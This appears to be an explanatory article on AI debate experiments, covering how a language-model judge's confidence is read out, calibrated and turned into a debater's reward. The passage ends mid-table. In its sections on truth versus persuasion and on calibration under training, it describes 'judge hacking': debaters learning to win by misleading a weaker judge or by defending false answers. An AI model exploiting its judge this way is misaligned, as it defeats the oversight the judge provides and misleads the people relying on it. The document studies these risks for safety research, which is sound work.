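# Language-model judges' confidence as a reward in AI debate experiments

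## How debate uses a judge's confidence as a reward

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two copies of a capable language model argue before a judge, which estimates which of them is right. In experiments that train models this way, the judge is usually another language model that is weaker or less informed than the debaters. Each debater is trained to increase its reward, which is the probability the judge assigns to that debater being right.

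The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers shape chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. Replacing the raters with a language model makes ratings cheap, but that model has systematic errors that a model in training can learn to exploit.

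### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge reads the exchange and names the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports beforehand or to hear every argument for either place, because two strong opponents pick out the one line of argument that decides the answer. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't rate a master's move but can see who won the game. The paper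 also draws an analogy with complexity theory. If the judge is any polynomial-time algorithm, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. A judge who only checks proposed answers can settle those in NP, which is believed to be a smaller class.

Debate in this proposal is a training method, and the trained model can answer questions without a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggested that a model trained on human verdicts could judge most of the debates. This judge could be less capable than the debaters, provided that judging is easier than debating. Their first experiment used a machine judge, a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two opposing players chose them.

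### One episode of training

Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 research update from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets out a debate between language models in pseudo-code. With the reward put in its simplest form, an episode runs like this:

1. A program draws a question with two possible answers, A and B.
2. The debater model receives two prompts, one telling it to argue for A and one for B, and writes a speech for each.
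3. The judge model reads the question and both speeches and gives each answer a probability, say 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.
4. Each speech earns the probability of its own side as a reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the debater's weights so that speeches like the first become a little more likely and speeches like the second a little less.

The scale of the reward differs between experiments. In the version that Bowman (2023) described in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. All the versions use the degree of the judge's confidence, not just its verdict. Irving and colleagues had already identified a reason to do this. If only winning counts, a debater that is behind has nothing to lose by trying a long shot, which may be a misleading statement.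 A graded score discourages the gamble whenever it worsens the expected result.

The debater never sees the true answer in this loop. Experimenters mostly use questions with an answer key so that they can measure what training does, but the key does not affect the debater's reward. If the judge puts 0.75 on a false answer, the speech for that answer gets a reward of 0.75. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, deliberately withhold the key from training because anyone who had such labels for a real task would train on them directly and would not need a judge. In one version of its experiment, Anthropic used the key to train the judge alongside the debater. Most other experiments freeze the judge while the debaters learn.

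### Who argues for what

The episode above is an assigned-side debate, in which prompts tell two debaters to defend opposite answers, one true and one false. The debaters may speak in turn or simultaneously. When they speak simultaneously, neither sees the other's speech until the next round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) both use assigned-side debate.

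Assigning sides departs from the 2018 game, where the agents choose their answers and may even choose the same one. Irving and colleagues saw it as a strength of their proposal that no one is forced to lie. For experiments, though, they too appointed one honest player and one liar, reasoning that if honesty beats any liar, it must be the best strategy. Bowman's reason for assigning sides is different. We cannot assume that a model asked to pick the correct side will pick the one it can best support, so the situation is closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

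In a proposer-critic debate, one player offers a solution and another comments on it. In Kenton and colleagues' version, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds the solution sound, so both players can win or both can lose.

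The debate protocol limits what training can improve. In an assigned-side debate, the answers are fixed and only the speeches change, so training can at best produce a better-informed judge. Training in a proposer-critic debate can improve the answers themselves. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried an intermediate form called open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent must defend the other.

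Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, in which the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this makes it a fairly easy baseline to beat. Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose, is a fairer comparison. Arnesen and colleagues added double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer but neither speaker has seen the other's. If debate does better than double consultancy, the difference comes from rebuttal.

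### Making the judge weaker

Debate is meant for supervisors who know less or reason less well than the model they supervise. An experiment therefore needs a similar gap between the debaters and the judge, and there are two common ways to create it.

One method is to hide a text from the judge. The standard material is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions on stories and articles. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, the word-pieces that language models process. The question writers read each text in full. Other people then had 40 seconds to skim or search it and five more seconds to choose an answer. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of these people got wrong, about half of the total. Readers without a time limit confirmed that each question had one clear answer and marked the most tempting wrong option.

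For a debate, experimenters take a HARD question and keep only the right answer and the tempting wrong one. Only the debaters can read the story. The stories are mostly old science fiction, so general knowledge is little help to the judge. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the human judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Debaters may quote the story, and a program checks each quotation against the text and marks it as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Length limits stop the debaters from copying out the story. Michael and colleagues allowed them to reveal about 1.8% of it per round, and Khan and colleagues capped the whole transcript at 900 words. The program checks only that the wording matches. Arnesen and colleagues print a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater says that they are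 missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plans for a community with many babies. The other says that they are after money, and quotes the grandfather talking about a hundred million dollars. Even if both lines are in the story, the judge still has to work out what they show about the journey.

Hiding text from the judge is a convenient but narrow way to simulate a supervisor less capable than the AI it oversees. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in access to information. A judge who can't see the story may benefit from debate simply because the debaters quote passages from it. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than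 from checking arguments better.

The other way is to use a less capable model as the judge and let it see everything. Kenton and colleagues (2026) train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solves about 66% of the problems alone, and the larger model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and a range of weaker models and human non-experts as judges. Using a weaker judge is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but the size of the gap is harder to state, because a gap on general benchmarks may be larger or smaller on the particular question under debate.

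### Measuring who wins and who is right

In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, in training or in testing. During training, the opponent improves at the same pace as the model. Programs such as AlphaZero learned Go and chess through self-play.

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its side. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run each pairing twice with the sides swapped and average the results. In self-play the average is one half regardless of skill, because the same model wins and loses every debate. To see whether a debater has become more persuasive, researchers have to match it against different models or earlier versions of itself.

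Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, condense many such matches into one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Neither measure can show whether the judge is right, because both are calculated without the true answer. Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy are calculated with it. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge's verdict is correct, usually measured in self-play so that both sides are equally skilled. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's own solutions that are correct. Training can raise the win rate while leaving both accuracies unchanged or lowering them.

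Full reinforcement learning repeats the episode above many times and changes the model's weights, which takes a lot of computing. Best-of-N sampling is an approximation that takes less. The program draws N speeches from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the judge, or a model used in its place, scores highest. This shows which speeches the reward favors among those the model can already produce.

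### Truth and persuasion

Suppose, for illustration, that a proposer writes two solutions to the same problem. In the first, which is correct, the proposer acknowledges that one step is hard to check, and the judge's confidence in the solution is 0.6. In the second, which is wrong, the proposer sounds certain throughout, and the judge's confidence is 0.8. Training on this reward shifts the model towards solutions like the second. Over thousands of problems, the reward could climb while the solutions got worse.

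A critic that exposes the error in the second solution might lower the judge's confidence in it to 0.3 and leave the correct solution at 0.6, so training would favour the correct one. But the critic earns its reward by lowering the judge's confidence, whether or not there is an error to find. A firm but baseless objection might lower confidence in the correct solution from 0.6 to 0.2. Whether training favours correct solutions therefore depends on whether real flaws lower the judge's confidence more than invented ones do. In an assigned-side debate, training improves the case for the false answer as well as the case for the true one, so the result depends on which case improves more.

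Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that it shows a dog, has to call the green spot a blade of grass. Alice answers that there should then be green above or below it too, and Bob needs another lie. If the claim holds in general, two well-trained debaters should end up in an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its strategy alone, and both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. When a listener at the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* feared that rewarding wins would reward manipulation, Julian Michael gave much the same argument, replying that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation.

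Using a judge's confidence as the reward may train debaters to be persuasive rather than correct, a worry the debate proposal acknowledges in a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" The proposal considers rewarding both agents for honesty instead, but concludes that this would be worse because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could agree on lies that sound consistent. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Bowman raised the possibility that judges have blind spots, kinds of argument on which they keep making mistakes however often someone corrects them. Researchers now use the term "judge hacking" for a debater's learning to exploit such weaknesses to raise its score by means unrelated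 to being correct.

I can't settle this by reasoning alone, and neither could Irving and colleagues, who wrote that whether their claim is true is an empirical question for each setting.

 

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) warns that on questions that are hard to verify, models may become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. The group nevertheless began with tasks that have checkable answers, reasoning that if debate training does not improve results there, it almost certainly will not on vaguer tasks.

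## Reading a probability from the judge and checking its calibration

A language model's verdict on a debate is text with no probability attached. Experimenters have to extract one, and their method affects the reward. If a judge gives nearly every winner a probability of 0.99, a well-supported speech and a careless speech for the same side receive almost the same reward. The graded score that Irving and colleagues recommended then effectively becomes a win-or-loss score. So before training, experimenters need a way to get a probability from the judge (a read-out) and a check that it matches how often the judge is right.

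### Three read-outs

The simplest way to get a probability from the judge is to ask for one. The prompt requests a verdict and a percentage, and a program extracts the number from the reply. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 and used only about twenty different values. Two comparable answers to the same prompt received the same score 66.5% of the time. Those scores measured quality rather than the probability of winning a debate, but a debate judge that gave similarly rounded numbers would assign the same reward to speeches of different quality, and the debater would learn nothing from the difference. Averaging several scores reduces ties. In a sample of 500 prompts, taking the mean of five independent scores cut the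 share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.

A finer number is available inside the model. At each step a language model computes a raw score for every token it could write next, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B", a program can read the scores of those two tokens, s(A) and s(B), and ignore the rest:

p(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)).

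Suppose the scores (token logits) are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. Then p(A) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, here 1.5, which is the natural logarithm of the odds on A.

The order of the speeches may have affected that 0.82. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges had strong biases, including one towards a position in the transcript, so they ran every judgment twice and swapped the debaters the second time. Suppose that after the swap the judge gives the same debater 0.60. The average, 0.71, is the better estimate. The gap of 0.22 comes from the order alone and could easily exceed the difference between a good speech and a mediocre one. Arnesen and colleagues instead put the debaters in random order. This keeps either side from gaining an advantage over many debates, but each reward still contains the bias.

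The remaining method is to have the judge decide several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and use the share of votes for a debater as the judge's confidence in that debater. If the judge favours A at a true rate p, the share in n votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.15 for eight votes and a rate of 0.75. A debater whose true rate is 0.75 will therefore get a reward of 1.0 in about one debate in ten, and 0.5 or less in about one in nine. Halving the standard error takes 32 votes. This noise is less harmful than a bias towards one position, because it averages out over many episodes.

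Debate studies have used all of these methods. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities to pick the most persuasive of several candidate speeches. Arnesen and colleagues tried stated numbers, found them unsatisfactory, and instead used the probabilities of the tokens that name each debater. Kenton and colleagues used the eight votes in their 2026 training experiment. Human judges, who have no token probabilities, state a number.

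### Judges that reason before they decide

Reading a probability from one token is straightforward when the judge answers immediately. But many judges now write out their reasoning first, which tends to make them more accurate, and that reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge states it.

Imagine a judge whose reasoning comes down on A's side in six attempts out of eight, and which then writes the matching verdict with probability 0.99. In any single attempt, the token probability is 0.99 for A or 0.99 for B. The judge's real uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it happens to produce. If r stands for a line of reasoning, the probability of a verdict for A is

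P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r),

summed over all the lines of reasoning that the judge might write. A single token gives P(A | r) for one of them. Repeated votes estimate the whole sum, because each vote follows a fresh piece of reasoning.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard corrections for overconfidence do not apply to judges of this kind, because those corrections adjust the scores of a single output token. The paper also uses AUROC to measure how well token probabilities separate right verdicts from wrong ones in seven judges that reason. AUROC is the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Using the largest token probability as the confidence gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, and four of the seven judges were within 0.04 of guessing.

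The result of voting also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The program divides the raw scores by the temperature before the softmax, then samples from the resulting probabilities. If the earlier judge, with a score difference of 1.5, answers immediately, the share of votes for A approaches 0.82 at temperature 1, the same as the token probability. At 0.7, the difference becomes 2.14 and the share approaches 0.90. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 votes at temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and got the best results with ten votes at 0.7, but that setting may not suit another judge. Votes also measure only consistency, so a judge that accepts the same bad argument every time gives it all eight votes.

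Some researchers combine a stated number with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version for a model that states its confidence as a decimal. Once the model has written "0.", a program reads the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d and computes

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05),

where the 0.05 moves each value to the middle of its range. If the digits 9, 8 and 6 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.86. A plain stated number would have come out as something above 0.9 in half of the attempts. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to both digits of a percentage, which turns a few clustered values into a continuous scale.

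*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveyed which commercial models reveal token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models never have, and Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4o. Many commercial judges therefore allow only stated numbers and repeated votes, and a researcher who wants token probabilities has to use an open model or an older one.

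### Measuring calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence can mean the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict, which runs from 0.5 to 1, or to a particular side, which runs from 0 to 1. A debater's reward uses the probability the judge assigns to that debater's side.

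A reliability diagram shows how well a judge is calibrated. The analyst sorts the judgments into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the judge is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of judgments it holds:

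ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the N judgments. Say a judge gives 60 verdicts at 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 verdicts at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The 60 verdicts are off by 0.1 and the other 40 by nothing, so the ECE is 0.06. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins. For this reason Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. It goes through the judgments in order of confidence, keeps a running total of the errors, and takes the distance between the highest and lowest points that the total reaches.

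The Brier score does without bins too. It is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. A judge that always reports 0.9 confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. It would get the same score by always reporting 0.5, so by this measure its confidence is no more useful than a constant 0.5. If it always reported 0.7, it would score 0.21. For a judge with this accuracy and one fixed confidence p, the score is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, where the squared term is the penalty for miscalibration.

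To get a Brier score below 0.21, the judge has to distinguish clear debates from doubtful ones. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.9 on half of the debates and is right in 90% of them, and gives 0.5 on the other half and is right in 50%. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but its Brier score falls to 0.17. The ECE doesn't reflect this improvement, because it is zero both for this judge and for the one that always gives 0.7.

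A well-calibrated judge can still be useless as a source of reward. In an assigned-side debate, if the program assigns the sides at random, each debater's answer is right half of the time. A judge that always gives both debaters 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, but every speech earns 0.5, so training can't favor better speeches over worse ones. A useful judge must be calibrated and also give true and false answers different probabilities.

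### Repairing an overconfident judge

Arnesen and colleagues reported two problems with GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. The probabilities it gave when asked were overconfident and clustered near the ends of the scale. It was also too agreeable. In consultancy, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had been trained, although the consultant was defending the right answer in only half of the cases. A consultant trained against such a judge would persuade it easily, which would make debate look better than it should in the comparison.

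To fix this, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, training it further on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Each transcript came with the human judge's verdict and confidence, between 50% and 100%. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that the human verdict was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned model was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy. Although it was trained to write its confidence as text, the best-calibrated measure was the token probability it assigned to each debater's name. After fine-tuning, these probabilities no longer clustered near 0 and 1.

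A plausible reason is that fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the training labels as probable as possible. If human judges chose debater A in 70 out of 100 similar transcripts, the average loss for a model that gives A a probability of p is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Fine-tuning therefore moves the probability of a debater's name towards the frequency with which people chose that debater. It doesn't correct the confidence figure as directly, because the model learns that figure by imitating what people wrote down, and people can be wrong about their own reliability.

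By the same argument, the judge may have learned to estimate what people would decide rather than which debater is right. Its labels were human verdicts, so its 0.7 means that about 70% of people would side with this debater. That equals the probability of being right only if people are themselves reliable. If, for example, human verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, at random, and people would choose A with probability q, then A is correct with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). At q = 0.95 this is 0.86, so a judge that predicts people perfectly would be overconfident about the truth by nine points, which is a tolerable error.

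Systematic errors would be worse than random ones. People presumably err most often when the false side has a persuasive case, and a judge trained on their verdicts learns to make the same errors. It will then give high probabilities to speeches that mislead people, which rewards debaters for writing more of them. The good results on held-out transcripts do not rule this out, because those transcripts came from the same debaters as the training examples.

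Arnesen and colleagues could have used the QuALITY answer key as labels instead of human verdicts. Human verdicts are arguably more realistic, because no key would exist for a question that nobody can answer. But the accuracy of those verdicts then limits how well the judge can be calibrated to the truth, and fine-tuning alone cannot correct their errors.

### Stated numbers or token probabilities?

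GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model. Later studies test the same ways of reading a probability from a language-model judge, though in most of them the judge compares or grades answers rather than deciding debates.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Each pair has one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, which chose the correct answer 77% of the time, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. More accurate models tended to have lower ECEs, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had different ECEs (0.18 and 0.26) despite similar accuracy (64% and 63%).

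The best way to read a probability from the judge depended on the model. For GPT-4o, stated numbers had the lowest error at 0.39, compared with 0.45 for token probabilities and 0.47 for ten repeated votes. For Mistral-Nemo, stated numbers had the highest error at 0.74, compared with 0.69 for votes and 0.65 for token probabilities.

Stated probabilities had a clearer advantage in Landesberg's comparison. A judge model compared 490 pairs of answers in two ways. In one, it answered with a letter, and the program read the token probabilities. In the other, the prompt asked for the probability that answer A was better. The table groups the judgments by the probability given to A and shows each group's average probability beside how often A was better according to the reference scores.

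| Probability given to A | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average error over the five ranges is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average weights the ranges equally, whereas the usual ECE weights each range by its number of judgments. Weighting by number would probably have increased the error for token probabilities, because most of them fell below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. When the token probability averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities were also inaccurate between 0.6 and 0.8, where A was better less than half of the time.

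Landesberg's explanation for the overconfident token probabilities is that a model told to output only "A" or "B" has already committed to an answer by the time it writes the letter, while a request for a probability makes it estimate its uncertainty.

This result and the apparently opposite one from Arnesen and colleagues concern different judges. Landesberg used an off-the-shelf model. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on about 1,600 human verdicts, which directly trained the token probabilities they then read. Neither result shows how the other judge would have behaved. Fine-tuning can make a judge's token probabilities the best available measure of its confidence, but without it they may be badly overconfident.

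The wording of the prompt can also change token probability substantially. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept five open models' answers to four sets of questions fixed, along with the models' stated confidence, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a confidence. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so it ranked the answers worse than stated confidence (0.70) after the bare question and better after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the context changed which of the two measures was better calibrated.

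Kim and Kang's models were answering questions, not judging debates, and most had fewer than ten billion parameters. Even so, their result makes it risky to assume that a ranking of read-outs from one experiment will hold in another. Arnesen's and Landesberg's experiments used different prompts as well as different models, training and tasks, so the prompt alone may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

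Hsiao argues that stated confidence now works better than token probabilities in newer models. On the OpenAI models that still reveal token probabilities, stated confidence has been ahead since the GPT-5 generation. However, the comparison measures how well scores for summaries agree with expert ratings, especially on subjective qualities, and does not directly measure calibration.

Hsiao tested the calibration of judges deciding whether a text is faithful to its source. A prompt that warned the judge about its past overconfidence and asked it to argue both sides reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error from 11.2% to 4.4%, but reduced the newer GPT-5.4's only from 12.7% to 9.1%. Almost all of the benefit came from the warning. Arguing both sides hardly changed calibration error by itself, so a judge may not become well calibrated just by considering two cases.

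*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), however, cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning are poor at stating their confidence, and that their stated confidence is usually less reliable than their token probabilities. This would matter for debate, since many current judges are such models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) sensibly concludes that different confidence signals are not interchangeable and that any evaluation should name the one it tests. For a debate experiment, this means checking the judge on debate transcripts, with the same prompt and read-out that will later supply the reward.

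### Reading the judge's internal state

Radharapu and colleagues estimated each judge's confidence from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, instead of from its output. For each judge, they trained a linear probe, a simple regression that uses the activations to predict whether the verdict is correct. They trained the probe on verdicts with known answers, minimising the Brier score, and left the judge unchanged.

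On questions that had a correct answer and came from the same source as the training data, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and about 0.2 for repeated votes. On JudgeBench, which the probe had not seen, its ECE rose to 0.077, still about half that of stated confidence. A probe needs only one run of the judge, while voting needs ten.

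On the easier RewardBench test, the ranking reversed, and stated confidence beat the probe for all six standard judges. Judges often claim to be nearly certain, which roughly matches their high accuracy on RewardBench but does badly on JudgeBench. Similarly, an experimenter who checks a debate judge on easy debates could wrongly conclude that its stated confidence is reliable on harder ones.

The probes also show that well-calibrated confidence can be a poor guide to which verdicts are correct. On JudgeBench, the probe for the Llama judge was well calibrated but had an AUROC of only 0.58. Its confidence was about right on average, yet when a correct verdict was compared with a wrong one, the correct one had the higher confidence only slightly more than half the time.

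Using the probe in debate has two practical obstacles. It needs access to the judge's activations, which commercial services do not provide, and it needs verdicts already known to be correct or incorrect. If the judge is trained further, the probe may also need retraining.

### Human judges and their confidence

Human verdicts can serve as training labels for a model judge, so people's calibration matters too. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people gave each answer a probability between 5% and 95%. Their Brier scores were lower after debates than after consultancies, and in debates they were, if anything, underconfident. When the debate was a fixed transcript, discarding judgments with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

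In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 participants, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Each participant gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

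Debate lowered participants' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so participants' confidence was worse than that baseline before the sessions. It was slightly better than the baseline after debate and much worse after consultancy.

Even after debate, the participants were not well calibrated. They were right 70% of the time, and someone equally accurate who always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21. They were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence, after both debate and consultancy.

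Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident after debates, while Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident. The choice of people and subject may explain the difference. Khan and colleagues trained their judges, kept 21 out of 30, and asked about stories the judges had never read. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose people with views on the subject. In both experiments debate left people better calibrated than consultancy did, which is encouraging for debate as a source of labels. But a model that learned from Rahman's participants would express confidence differently from one that learned from Khan's.

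### Why calibration need not survive training

All these measurements describe a judge on a particular collection of speeches. Training the debaters changes the speeches, so the judge can lose its calibration even if its weights and the score it would give any particular speech stay the same.

If a judge gives 0.9 to 100 speeches, and 90 of them argue for the true answer and 10 for a false one, the judge is perfectly calibrated on those speeches. If training then makes false speeches that score 0.9 five times as common, without changing the number of true ones, the group contains 90 speeches for the true answer and 50 for a false one. Only 64% of the speeches scored 0.9 now argue for the true answer. The Brier score on this group rises from 0.09 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 the judge would get by always saying 0.5.

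The fivefold increase is an assumption of the example, but assigned-side debate gives some reason to worry about one because it rewards persuasive speeches for either answer. A false case that starts at 0.3 has much more room to improve than a true case that already scores 0.9, so the largest gains in reward may come from learning to defend false answers.

Training could also make the true speeches five times as common instead. Then 450 of the 460 speeches given a probability of 0.9 would be true, or 98%. The judge would be underconfident, which does little harm. An experimenter can't predict which of these shifts will happen from good calibration before training.

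A judge can also become miscalibrated because the speakers are unfamiliar. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on transcripts by people and GPT-4-Turbo. When it judged consultants based on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, it sided with them only 36% of the time at first, although they were right in half of the cases. By the end of the consultants' training, it sided with them 50% of the time because they had become more convincing. The judge had become no more accurate, so the matching rates don't show that its calibration had improved.

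An analyst could recalibrate the judge using a fresh set of speeches and an answer key, which would show that speeches scored 0.9 are now true only 64% of the time, and correct the score to 0.64. This makes the judge's confidence calibrated again but does not fix the reward, because the 90 true and 50 false speeches all have the same score, and no formula that takes only the score can separate them. To separate them, the judge would have to detect something in the false speeches that it has so far missed.

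Another response is to keep training the judge on the debaters' latest speeches, which requires labels for them. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen, and acknowledge that rewarding debaters this way requires dealing with the risk of hacking more directly than rewarding them based on reference answers. Carro and colleagues call preventing such exploitation an open challenge, and cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters learned to hack a weaker judge.

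An experimenter with an answer key can at least check whether the judge stays calibrated by redrawing the reliability diagram at intervals during training. Without a key, the experimenter can see only that the judge's confidence in the winning side rises, which happens both when the arguments improve and when they mislead the judge.

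## Turning the judge's probability into a debater's reward

After the judge assigns a probability p to a debater's side, the experimenter chooses a formula to turn p into a reward. No formula in use gives a lower reward for a higher p. The formulas differ in how much a given rise in p increases the reward, which affects how strongly training reinforces each speech and whether debaters benefit from taking risks.

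### The reward formulas

In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the experimenters rewarded the speech for A with s(A) − s(B), the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answer tokens, and the speech for B with s(B) − s(A). With the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the rewards are 1.5 and −1.5. Each reward equals the log odds, or logit, of the answer the speech defends, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability for that answer. The experimenters at first added a score from a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a text, but later found that they could leave it out.

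The other common choices are the probability itself, its logarithm, and a simple win or loss. The table shows the reward for a speech under each formula.

| Reward | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Log | log p | −2.30 | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
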